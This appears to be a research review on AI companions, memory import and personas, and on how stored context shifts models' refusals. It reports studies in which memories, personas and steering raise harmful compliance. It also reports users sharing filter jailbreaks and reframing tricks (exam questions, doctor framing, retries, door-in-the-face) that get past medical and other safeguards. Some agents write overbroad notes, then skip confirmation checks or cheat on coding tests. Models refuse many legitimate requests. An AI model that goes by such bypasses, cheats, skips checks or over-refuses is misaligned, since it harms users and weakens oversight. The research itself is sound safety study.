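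According to Lai, the protesters saw the companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To someone who believes this, a copy of Rui on Gemini would be somebody else, so the only remedy is to persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision. Wu's figures fit this reading, since 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o complained that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

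Other users believed the opposite. A poster in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues said that a companion had started on GPT and was "now running in Kindroid", another chatbot service. Respondents to Lee and colleagues' survey were sharply divided over whether a companion could move between platforms, and most preferred to stay where they were. Belief probably explains some of the difference between the studies, but how each study found its subjects could also explain much of it.

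People use #Keep4o to put pressure on a company. Someone who has moved a companion to Claude has less reason to post under the hashtag, and announcing the move would weaken the demand. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is a place to ask for help, but even there, only 181 of the 2,000 sorted threads (about 9%) fall under the two topics that mention migration, and one of those topics also covers general experiences with different models. In long interviews about how people managed the relationship, six of 13 described moving a companion. People seem willing to describe a move if asked, but they seldom make it the subject of a public post.

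Timing also matters, but it is only part of the explanation. The nine days Lai studied ended before safety routing began, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o in that time, so many people had no need to move. Wu's collection covers both the routing dispute and the final retirement, but few of its posts are about alternatives.

Wu's 2.3% is also provisional. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each post a single main theme, so a complaint that mentioned moving in passing would be counted under another theme. Wu had checked the coding of users' reasons, on 200 posts with one human coder, but had not yet run the same checks on the themes.

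In 42% of the protest posts that made a specific demand, users wanted access to GPT-4o restored or kept. In 21%, they wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing and safety restrictions. Lai found complaints about users' rights in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", against about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such language, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference is consistent with a well-known finding in psychology that people resist a restriction more when somebody openly imposes it.

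These samples can't show how common carryover is. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection chose to join a campaign, and the people in Lee and colleagues' survey and interviews volunteered to talk about their relationships. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment is closer to a population figure, but it measures attachment rather than carryover. Many of those users may never have written a persona file, and many others may have moved their memories to another service without being attached.

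Whether anyone came to harm is just as uncertain. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said their companions reduced their loneliness or helped them work through trauma, while survey respondents described safety replies as hurtful, but the study had no comparison group and didn't follow anyone over time. The clearest sign of harm comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who found people repeatedly trying to repair a companion they believed was recoverable. One user would load an archive of old conversations into a chatbot, watch the character fail again and start over. The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". The archive may have prolonged the user's grief, but the post doesn't make clear how they would have coped without it, and the loss itself was already painful.

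### Character.AI's filters

On Character.AI, where people create fictional characters for others to chat with, users are more open about wanting to get around safeguards. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts. Many people used the service for romantic role-play or to develop stories, and 63% of the most popular characters came with an intimate relationship already written in.

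The company's filters could stop a reply halfway through, sometimes just as a scene reached its climax. Users also blamed the filters for duller characters. Some asked on Reddit for advice on "jailbreaking", shared wording they had tried and congratulated one another on the results ("how did you get it past the filter?"). These users wanted to continue a scene rather than rescue a long-standing partner, and they readily called this a jailbreak. The woman with the safe room would have disliked the word, but she too was trying to keep an imagined situation going after a safeguard had interrupted it.

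The filters had a purpose that the role-players may not have shared. Other users complained that characters turned sexual without prompting, including in stories about parents and children, and one was upset by a description of sexual coercion. Kieserman and colleagues found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much, but these counts don't show which problem did more harm.

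The posts date from 2024 or earlier, when many of Character.AI's users were minors. The company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s. Some of the people trading techniques may therefore have been the minors the filters were meant to protect. A 15-year-old who wants a more exciting story has no harmful intent but could still be harmed by getting it.

Kieserman and colleagues do not report how many users tried to get past the filters, and they did not examine the conversations themselves. Their evidence that the techniques worked consists of users showing off their successes, and people whose attempts failed would have had less to post.

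### Memory import as a product feature

AI companies now offer everyone a way to do what companion users did by hand. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* invites people to bring their "preferences and context" from another chatbot. The user copies a prompt from Anthropic into the old chatbot, then pastes the answer into Claude's memory settings. The prompt, which also appears in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, begins by telling the old chatbot that the user is moving to another service.

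Google took the same idea further by letting its chatbot Gemini import memories, preferences and chat history from other apps, as Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch*. The feature became available in the UK from the end of April, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*. People can download their full history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file to Gemini, as Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains. By October 2026, Meta could also import chat files, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

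There are good reasons to let users bring their data to a new chatbot. Without this option, they are stuck with one company, even if a rival has a better safety record. An import may also make the new chatbot safer by including information it would otherwise lack, such as a serious allergy or a past eating disorder.

But an import includes more than facts. Google's *Make the switch* (2026), an announcement for the Arab world, lists "key preferences, relationships, and personal context". A preference about how a chatbot should answer works much like an instruction. A full chat history also contains thousands of the old model's replies, which could serve as examples of its tone and the requests it accepted. If the old chatbot wrote the summary, it may have included its inferences about the user.

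In an invented example, a user complains about a hygiene warning in a mayonnaise recipe, and the chatbot notes that the user "prefers answers without safety disclaimers". The user later switches services to save money and pastes the old chatbot's summary into the new one without reading it closely. Months later, the user asks the new chatbot about combining two medicines. If the model applies the preference, it may leave out a warning that it would have given a stranger. The user has unknowingly set up a standing workaround on a service that had never shown them a disclaimer. It takes experiments like the one with Audrey's hiking memories to determine how much such background text changes a model's answers.

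Tech and Social Cohesion points out that people can't easily choose which parts of their history to move, so they may transfer details of a health scare and a family argument along with their work. The new company's terms then apply to all of it, including its rules on using conversations to train AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory to demonstrate an alternative. It runs on the user's own device, searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude file for keywords and patterns, and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, finances or location, so that the user can remove or edit them. A line about disclaimers is not obviously private, so a user could remove every embarrassing detail and still import that line.

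## How saved memories and personas change a model's refusals

A stored line about disclaimers can affect a chatbot's answers because the product passes it to the model along with the user's next question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write this as a short formula:

p = [M ‖ q]

M is the stored text about the user, q is the new question, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The product may join q to all of M or only to the few entries that look most relevant, and many products put M in the same part of the input as the company's own instructions. The model receives the combined text p, not q alone, so two people can send the same question and get different replies. A persona file works the same way but mainly describes the chatbot.

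Some of the difference comes from the model's guess about why the person is asking. In an invented example, 100 people send the same ambiguous question about starting fires, and half of them mean harm. Camping stories appear in the saved memories of 20 of the harmless people and 5 of the others. Of the 25 people with these stories, 20 are harmless, or 80%, compared with 50% of the whole group. A model doesn't do this calculation, but its training text contains many campers asking about campfires.

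This kind of guess is often right, and it can keep the model from wrongly refusing a real camper. It does harm when the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it, because the person's purpose then shouldn't determine whether the model answers.

### Intent legitimation

Guo and colleagues, who tested the simulated user Audrey, call this failure intent legitimation. Truthful, harmless memories lead the model to assume a harmless purpose, which makes a harmful request look justified. Unlike a jailbreak, this doesn't require anyone to write a trick prompt. The user can make the request in the same words that the model would refuse from a stranger.

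Guo and colleagues' benchmark, PS-Bench, uses ten simulated users whose past conversations cover hobbies, work, routines and plans. They combined five models with five memory systems, which store details from past conversations and retrieve some for each new message. Each model answered the same harmful requests both with three retrieved memories and with none. The requests came from eight categories, including self-harm, hate speech and financial crime, and a separate program classified each answer as harmful or not.

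Memory raised the average attack success rate in all 25 combinations:

| Model | Without memory | With memory (lowest to highest of five systems) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14.50% | 24.51% to 29.33% | 69.0% to 102.3% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 23.13% | 26.79% to 29.66% | 15.8% to 28.2% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 11.75% | 19.89% to 24.91% | 69.3% to 112.0% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 8.63% | 13.95% to 22.23% | 61.6% to 157.6% |
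| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 9.00% | 21.41% to 30.93% | 137.9% to 243.7% |

GPT-4o's rate was highest with a memory system called MemU, where it slightly more than doubled, from 14.50% to 29.33%.

The relative increases range from 15.8% to 243.7%, partly because the models started at different rates. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 23% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 9%. With the least favourable memory system, both reached about 30%. Some categories changed far more than the average. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate for self-harm requests went from 1% to 39.8% with a memory system called A-Mem.

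Some of the test requests are mild, so a doubled rate doesn't mean that GPT-4o gave out dangerous instructions twice as often. The requests include "Should I sell sex?" and a question about why the president is "so damn stupid". One in the privacy category is for the chatbot to confirm the user's own address, which most users would want it to do. The judging program agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers, so the choice of requests is a bigger concern than the judging.

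The models were also instructed to reply in a natural, spoken tone and use relevant memories where appropriate. A commercial chatbot has different instructions and often has filters outside the model, so the rates themselves probably wouldn't apply to a particular product.

### Which memories matter

Guo and colleagues suspected that a memory does the most harm when it is about the same subject as the request. To test this, they wrote 50 extra conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. None contained anything unsafe. They added each theme's conversations to the histories of two simulated users and sent the same harmful requests as before.

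The attack success rate rose mainly where the theme matched the request, as money trouble matches financial crime. Elsewhere it stayed about the same or fell. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation that any extra text distracts a model from its safety training. The pattern also fits how memory systems work, since they retrieve stored details that resemble the new message. A question about fires will tend to bring up Audrey's hiking trips rather than her taste in films.

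For GPT-4o-mini with the memory system LDAgent, the rate also rose with the number of memories, from 23.1% with none to 25.1% with one, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. Guo and colleagues emphasise shared themes over quantity in explaining their results, but their figures suggest that both play a part.

Some memory systems also keep a standing description of the user's personality. Adding these persona fields to the retrieved memories raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 28.05% to 33.64% with LDAgent and from 28.73% to 35.38% with MemOS. Self-harm and medical requests were among the worst affected. A companion user's documents often contain both a description of the user and a record of shared events.

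Guo and colleagues also tested requests tailored to each simulated user's life, with a hidden illegal or unsafe purpose. The results varied a lot between users. Deborah had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 15.8% of her requests without memory and 40.8% with MemOS. For Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines, the rate rose from 6.6% to 15.9%.

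Ten simulated users are too few to establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that emotionally dependent users are more at risk, which would matter a great deal for people with AI companions if true. James, another of the ten, had a slightly larger rise than Deborah with the same memory system, from 12.2% to 38.6%.

Guo and colleagues also examined the lists of numbers that Qwen3-8B uses internally to represent text. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different patterns in these numbers. When the researchers added memories to harmful requests, the patterns moved toward the harmless ones. This fits intent legitimation, although adding ordinary text on an unrelated subject might have had the same effect.

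### A biography that made models more cautious

Personal information can also make a model refuse more. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) gave AI agents 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. Some agents first received a few lines about the user, a project coordinator who likes reading and films and occasionally travels. Others received the same lines plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

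DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks with no biography, 56.8% with the short one and 61.9% with the added sentence. GPT-5.2's refusals rose from 48.9% to 52.8% and then 59.1%. Refusals also rose for most of the other models, but the effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically reliable after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

The difference from PS-Bench is more likely due to relevance than to newer models, which can't fully explain it because a version of DeepSeek 3.2 appears in both studies. Yildirim put the same biography before every task, and a detail such as a fondness for films gives a model no reason to help with fraud. A memory system instead searches for whatever in the user's past is closest to the request. Among other differences, Yildirim tested agents carrying out tasks with tools, while Guo and colleagues tested conversation.

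The extra caution also led to more refusals of harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them without a biography, 38.1% with one, and 46.0% when the user mentioned a mental health condition. Someone whose harmless requests were refused that often might reasonably stop mentioning the condition or delete it from saved memory. This workaround would be benign, but it would also remove information the chatbot might need if the person were later in crisis.

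### Irrelevant memories and flattery

In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often stored memories distort ordinary answers that they should have no bearing on. They didn't test refusals. They tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a memory from one part of life could intrude on an unrelated question, and 200 in which a stored belief could lead the model to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). They used another 100 cases to check whether the models used helpful memories.

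The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate on both, at 4% and 59%. Three models failed every sycophancy case.

These rates overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to search for cases that cause failures. One model wrote a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judge scored how badly they failed. The program then produced variations on the cases with the worst scores and repeated the process. The researchers tested the most effective cases on three further models, and human reviewers checked that the results were realistic.

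The figures are raised further because each model answered every case in these two groups three times, and one bad answer was enough to count the case as a failure. If the tries were independent and every case had the same chance of failing on each one, a 53% failure rate over three tries would mean about 22% per answer, since 1 − 0.78³ is roughly 0.53.

Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy cases still approximate the risk in real use, because they closely resemble realistic conversations. But realistic cases can be rare, and the search selected these cases too because models failed on them. The benchmark is more convincing as evidence that memory causes the problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between cases, failures from irrelevant memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level.

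### Written personas

Experiments on personas, unlike those on memory, usually give the model a character of its own. Their results seem to conflict. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote personality descriptions of about 50 words and put them in the model's instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 3.3% of harmful requests without a description and 17.3% on average with one. Some of the personalities were manipulative or reckless, which helps explain the increase.

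Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned fictional characters to seven models. At the start of a conversation, the models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when playing a character than when not. One test question asks how to "snipe" a local politician. A small model playing Michael Scott, the hapless manager in *The Office*, took this to mean exposing the politician's failings. Without the character, the same model refused. The persona seems to have changed how the model interpreted the question, much as the hiking memories did for Audrey.

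A persona can also strengthen refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), a detailed "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A minimal version raised it by only half as much. Models that had been trained further on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 refused nothing, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which contained no safety examples and apparently erased the models' earlier habit of refusing. By their account, a persona can only amplify behaviour that the model still has.

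Differences between the characters explain most of this disagreement. Models refuse more when told to act as a safety monitor and less when playing a vampire or a villain. But very different characters can also have a similar effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked an open model from OpenAI to divide points between groups of people, which it often refused to do. Adding a one-sentence persona sharply reduced the refusals, whether the persona was warm and cooperative or sceptical and independent.

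None of these experiments used an affectionate partner with months of shared history. The closest match may be a highly agreeable and highly conscientious personality tested by Li and colleagues. As a written description, it was among the safest they tested on Llama, with an attack success rate of 3.8%. This is mildly reassuring about persona files that describe only a kind character, but many companion users' files also contain rules and memories.

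Li and colleagues also tried adding five harmless sample exchanges in the character's style. Llama's average rate fell from 17.3% to 5.9%, and the average for Google's Gemma-3-27B fell from 31.6% to 2.8%. The two Qwen models improved much less. Importing a full chat history might therefore be safer on some models than pasting in a short description, if most of its exchanges are harmless. However, a companion user's history, unlike these chosen examples, may include replies that the new model is supposed to avoid.

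### Changing a persona from inside the model

The most dramatic results come from activation steering, a technique that changes a model's internal numbers and leaves the text alone. Researchers first run prompts that call for a trait, such as compliance, and prompts that call for its opposite. They average the internal numbers for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, serves as a direction for the trait. While the model is answering a new question, they add a multiple of that direction to its internal state, h:

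h ← h + αv

The number α sets how hard they push.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used this method to make two small models more compliant. Steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 97.4% of 313 harmful requests to 1.6%, but only about 42% of the steered answers actually complied. Another 56% were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful information. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

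Zhong and Li then removed the compliant direction at a late stage of Llama's processing, and refusals returned to 96.8%. Removing a random direction at a nearby stage had no effect. They conclude that the steered model still forms the internal signal for refusing, but that the persona stops it from reaching the answer. If so, a model's character and its refusals are linked inside the network, which helps explain how a persona file could affect safety.

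However, we can infer little about written personas from the size of this effect. A written persona only adds words to the prompt, and there may be no words that put a model into the state that steering creates. Steering also requires direct access to the model's internal workings, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have. Someone who runs an AI companion at home could in principle steer the model, but not by pasting in a persona file.

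Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly by giving models the same personalities in writing and through steering. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Written description | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Steering a model toward a personality was far more dangerous than describing the personality in writing on Llama, and far less dangerous on the other three models. Which personalities were most dangerous could also change with the method. The agreeable, conscientious one was very safe on Llama in writing but had a rate of 81.8% when Li and colleagues steered the model toward it. The gap remained after they adjusted the steering strength so that the personality was equally noticeable on harmless prompts. Part of the reason may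 be that Llama's direction for conscientiousness points away from its direction for refusal. A written description of a conscientious person doesn't have this side effect, at least not to the same degree.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggests the opposite. They ran their eight fictional characters through scripted conversations of more than 100 rounds, each consisting of one message and one reply. They then made ten copies of each conversation, each ending at a different point, and asked the same test questions at the end of every copy.

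As the conversations grew longer, the models playing characters refused more harmful requests, until they behaved much like models not playing a character. Near the start, one model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about how to make a killing as painful as possible, but it refused after 102 rounds.

The characters were fading, with words typical of each character becoming rarer in the replies and words typical of a standard AI assistant becoming more common. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's instructions describe the character only once, so the description makes up less and less of the input. Some of the extra caution was excessive, mainly in conversations about the character's own life. Late in one of these, a model playing the teenager Juno MacGuff declined to give out Minnie Mouse's home address.

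OpenAI's statement and this experiment's results may both be right, because they concern different kinds of conversation. The scripted users asked about favourite books, a trip to Lyon or a shortbread recipe, and then abruptly made a harmful request. A person in distress may spend hours on one painful subject, and the PS-Bench results suggest that earlier text is dangerous when it shares a theme with the request. OpenAI can also observe how its products behave with real users, but its statement was a general acknowledgement and doesn't show how often safeguards weaken or by how much.

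Conversation length alone may not matter much. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their cases at the end of longer conversations, some of which led up to the final question and some of which were about other subjects. The failure rates stayed close to those for single questions.

The fading of characters is less reassuring when users carry prompts from one chat to the next. A companion user who pastes the persona file into a new chat puts the description back at the beginning, where Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the most harmful compliance. An anchor phrase might also refresh the character partway through. Someone who reloads the persona every few days may never reach the point where the model's usual caution returns, although none of these studies tested that.

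Saved memory can also build up over many short conversations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that AI agents doing routine office work, such as handling email and scheduling, behave more riskily as harmless memories accumulate, with no attacker involved. In one kind of failure, routine tasks had made handling information close to people's login details seem normal. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) introduces a bilingual benchmark for a related problem, in which everyday conversations gradually change the stored memory itself in risky ways.

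### Notes that models write for themselves

Many of the refusal experiments used models that are no longer current, such as GPT-4o. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent results and covers newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Its results concern unsafe actions and bad judgement, not refusals of harmful requests.

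Liang and colleagues let the models write their own memories. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the researchers gave the agent that note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where a check would have revealed a problem.

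Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of trials. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task, even though the users had only approved a trivial chore. The scenarios were designed to expose this failure, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. A judging model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. In one, the agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions" but left out the small task that had prompted the remark, in effect creating a standing workaround that the user never requested. Accurate records didn't fully solve the problem. When Liang and colleagues supplied the original conversation instead of the note, the same two models still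 skipped the check in 10% to 60% of trials.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about users' opinions. Once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, it applies that guidance to subjects the user never mentioned. These findings make it more plausible that a complaint about one mayonnaise recipe could become a general rule against safety warnings, as in the earlier example.

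Saved memories can make a model stricter as well as more permissive. In a study by Liang and colleagues, some simulated users described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. Others complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. With notes from their conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In both cases, the model applied a preference where it no longer helped the user.

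More capable models were not consistently safer. One test used coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Notes that Opus 4.8 had written after legitimate work repairing outdated tests raised its cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's own notes raised its rate only from 18% to 19%. But the notes about uncritical feedback affected Fable 5 badly, and it wrongly found flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments. These results don't establish how prone newer models are to intent legitimation compared with GPT-4o.

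A more basic gap is that the refusal experiments use deliberately harmful requests, which most people with a persona file or a long saved memory rarely send. They are more likely to ask an ordinary question whose answer should include a warning, or one whose safe answer depends on their own health or state of mind. Neither kind of question calls for a refusal, so a dangerous reply to either would not show up in the attack success rate.

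To test this, researchers would need to ask current models everyday questions with and without real persona files and memory exports, used with their owners' permission. They would need to run the models inside the products people use, because a filter or safety routing might block a harmful response that the model would allow. They would also have to count the false refusals that the extra context prevents. For a user with a serious allergy or an unusual job, the same memory could remove a needless refusal in one conversation and a necessary warning in another.

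## What users do after a refusal

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot what dose of a blood thinner would be dangerous, and the chatbot refuses. The student could give up, ask again, reword the question, mention an exam, write in another language or open a different chatbot, and so could someone who wanted to poison a relative.

Many people try again after a refusal. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. About 42% of those who answered the question had been refused an answer, and roughly two-thirds of that group (231 of 351 people) had tried to get it anyway. The mid-2024 survey didn't separate false refusals from justified ones.

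### How often models refuse acceptable requests

The usual measure is the counterpart of the attack success rate:

false refusal rate = (acceptable requests refused) / (acceptable requests sent)

The result depends heavily on which requests the researchers choose. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The collections' creators had labelled 5,914 of these harmless, though many look dangerous at first sight. Jordan counted a refusal only if two judging models agreed on it, both from companies other than the maker of the model under test. These are the rates for three of the harmless collections:

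| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| **GPT-5.6 sol** | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Models now answer almost every prompt in XSTest, the oldest of the three benchmarks, but still refuse many in FalseReject. Neither rate measures how often models refuse in everyday use, because the prompts are designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

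Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are identified. Searching for stock refusal phrases would have put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% across all 7,664 prompts, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers the question.

The table leaves out requests that a separate filter stopped. This makes little difference for most of the models, but a filter stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times the share that the model itself refused. According to Jordan, only the model's own refusals depend on earlier messages in the conversation, so explaining the purpose of a question may not help if a filter stopped it.

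False refusal rates for medical questions vary widely, even for a single model. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions soon after Anthropic released it in June 2026 (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). The model refused 17.4% of MedQA, which imitates the American medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses of rare diseases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of MedQA and none of RareBench.

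The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. About 92% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam, so a student would probably have run into more of them than a practising doctor.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 mental health conversations, Opus 5 refused 10, and no other model refused any. Refusals were more common in biology research. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20.0% of legitimate research requests, and three models, including GPT-5.5, refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused legitimate requests more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%), so its refusals were a poor guide to risk.

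The available figures for legal and security questions are harder to apply to real products because they cover only one experimental filter's mistakes, not refusals by the models themselves. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on six small open models. Depending on the model, it wrongly blocked 0.4% to 6.3% of harmless questions about law, up to 12.1% of those about security and 3.1% to 13.7% of those about health.

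### Asking again and asking for less

The student's easiest option is to send the same question again. A model's output is partly random, so a borderline question can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. Jordan took the prompts that each model had refused, left out the openly harmful ones, and sent the rest four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, between 1.9% (GPT-5.6 sol) and 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these prompts got both refusals and answers. A looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed gave a range of 21.8% to 34.5%, so these shares are rough.

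Asking again can get an answer to prompts that models answer inconsistently. In a later run, models answered these prompts 23.1% of the time. If every prompt had that chance on each try, five tries would produce at least one answer about 73% of the time. Repeating a prompt gives the model no new information about the user, so it helps a student and someone planning a poisoning equally.

Many users would ask again in the same chat, where the first refusal becomes part of the input. Jordan tested the effect of an earlier refusal using 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion of some type of organisation. After refusing an unrelated request, five of nine models answered these questions less often than in a new chat, but two answered more often. Starting a new chat would therefore help only with some models.

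A user might also ask for less. Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes do this deliberately, making a large request they expect to be refused and then the smaller one they wanted. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. It worked well on Opus 5, which answered 29.3% of Jordan's opinion questions when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. When Jordan used refused requests from the public collections, no model became significantly more willing to answer.

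Asking for an explanation was far more reliable. Jordan rewrote 265 inconsistently refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. For 263 of the rewritten requests, the judges never agreed on a refusal in four tries. None of the originals came from the openly harmful collections. Jordan also didn't test rewordings that still asked for the usable content, so some of the improvement could come from the new wording.

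A student who is refused an answer about how much of a blood thinner is dangerous could instead ask why too much of it causes bleeding. This gets past the refusal without really defeating the safeguard, because the answer is much less useful to a poisoner. It serves a student who wants to understand the drug, but doesn't help if the exam asks for the dose.

Rewording a refused request without changing what it asks for may do little. Okonkwo and colleagues sent Fable 5 a plainer version of the RareBench questions it had refused, leaving out the original's description of a specialist's diagnostic work. Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them, and it might have answered some of the others if the researchers had repeated the original wording. Its refusals were not entirely consistent. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, it answered two and refused the third.

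### Giving a reason

The student could mention the nursing course. How much a stated reason should count depends on who else gives it:

odds that the user is honest after giving the reason = odds before × (share of honest users who give it ÷ share of dishonest users who give it)

Suppose 90 of every 100 people who ask about the dose are honest. Half of the honest people say they study or work in health care, but only one of the ten dishonest people does. The claim raises the odds that someone is honest from 9:1 to 45:1. Word then spreads that the claim works, and nine of the ten dishonest people start making it. The odds that someone who makes the claim is honest fall to 5:1, so a real nurse who mentions the job now deserves slightly more suspicion than the average person asking.

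A model can't check a user's claim to be a professional unless the company offers verified access, where the company confirms the user's credentials outside the chat. Sounding like a professional may not help either. The ten conversations that Opus 5 refused in *HealthBench-Psych* were mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice. Ten cases are too few to tell whether that voice affected the refusals.

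Writing fiction is another reason users try to get past a refusal. One person in Grosse and Ebert's survey had done so while writing a book with a gory scene. A poisoning in a novel usually only has to convince readers, so a model can often write the scene without giving the dose. If the user keeps asking for exact quantities, the story no longer explains the request, whether the user is a novelist who likes research or someone who invented the plot to get help with a real poisoning.

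### Exam questions and doctors' advice

A July 2026 experiment, *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026), compared giving a reason with simply insisting. It tested a small medical model that Google publishes for others to build on. Google's documentation rules out five kinds of answer: specific doses, firm diagnoses, prescriptions, verdicts on whether two drugs are safe together, and advice that someone can skip emergency care. Buskila wrote 50 questions for each kind, phrased each question six ways and ran each version three times, producing 4,500 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was of a kind Google rules out.

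The plain questions drew such an answer 29.0% of the time. Demanding an answer raised this only to 32.1%, and telling the model to ignore what it knew raised it to 32.7%, differences small enough to be chance. Repeating the question three times had a modest effect (37.3%). Presenting it as a licensing-exam question had the largest, at 53.1%. In the doctor version, the user reported unsafe advice from a doctor and asked whether the model agreed, which raised the rate to 43.7%. The effects differed greatly by subject:

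| Type of answer | Plain question | Exam question | Doctor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | 32.9% | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| **Dose** | 17.3% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| **Prescription** | 5.3% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| **Skipping emergency care** | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.3% |
| **Combining drugs** | 87.3% | 91.3% | 50.7% |

The exam version worked best for diagnosis and doses, the kind of knowledge an exam would test. Only the doctor version weakened the safeguard for emergencies. The doctor version also made the model less likely to give a verdict on combining drugs, perhaps because asking the model whether it agreed prompted it to object.

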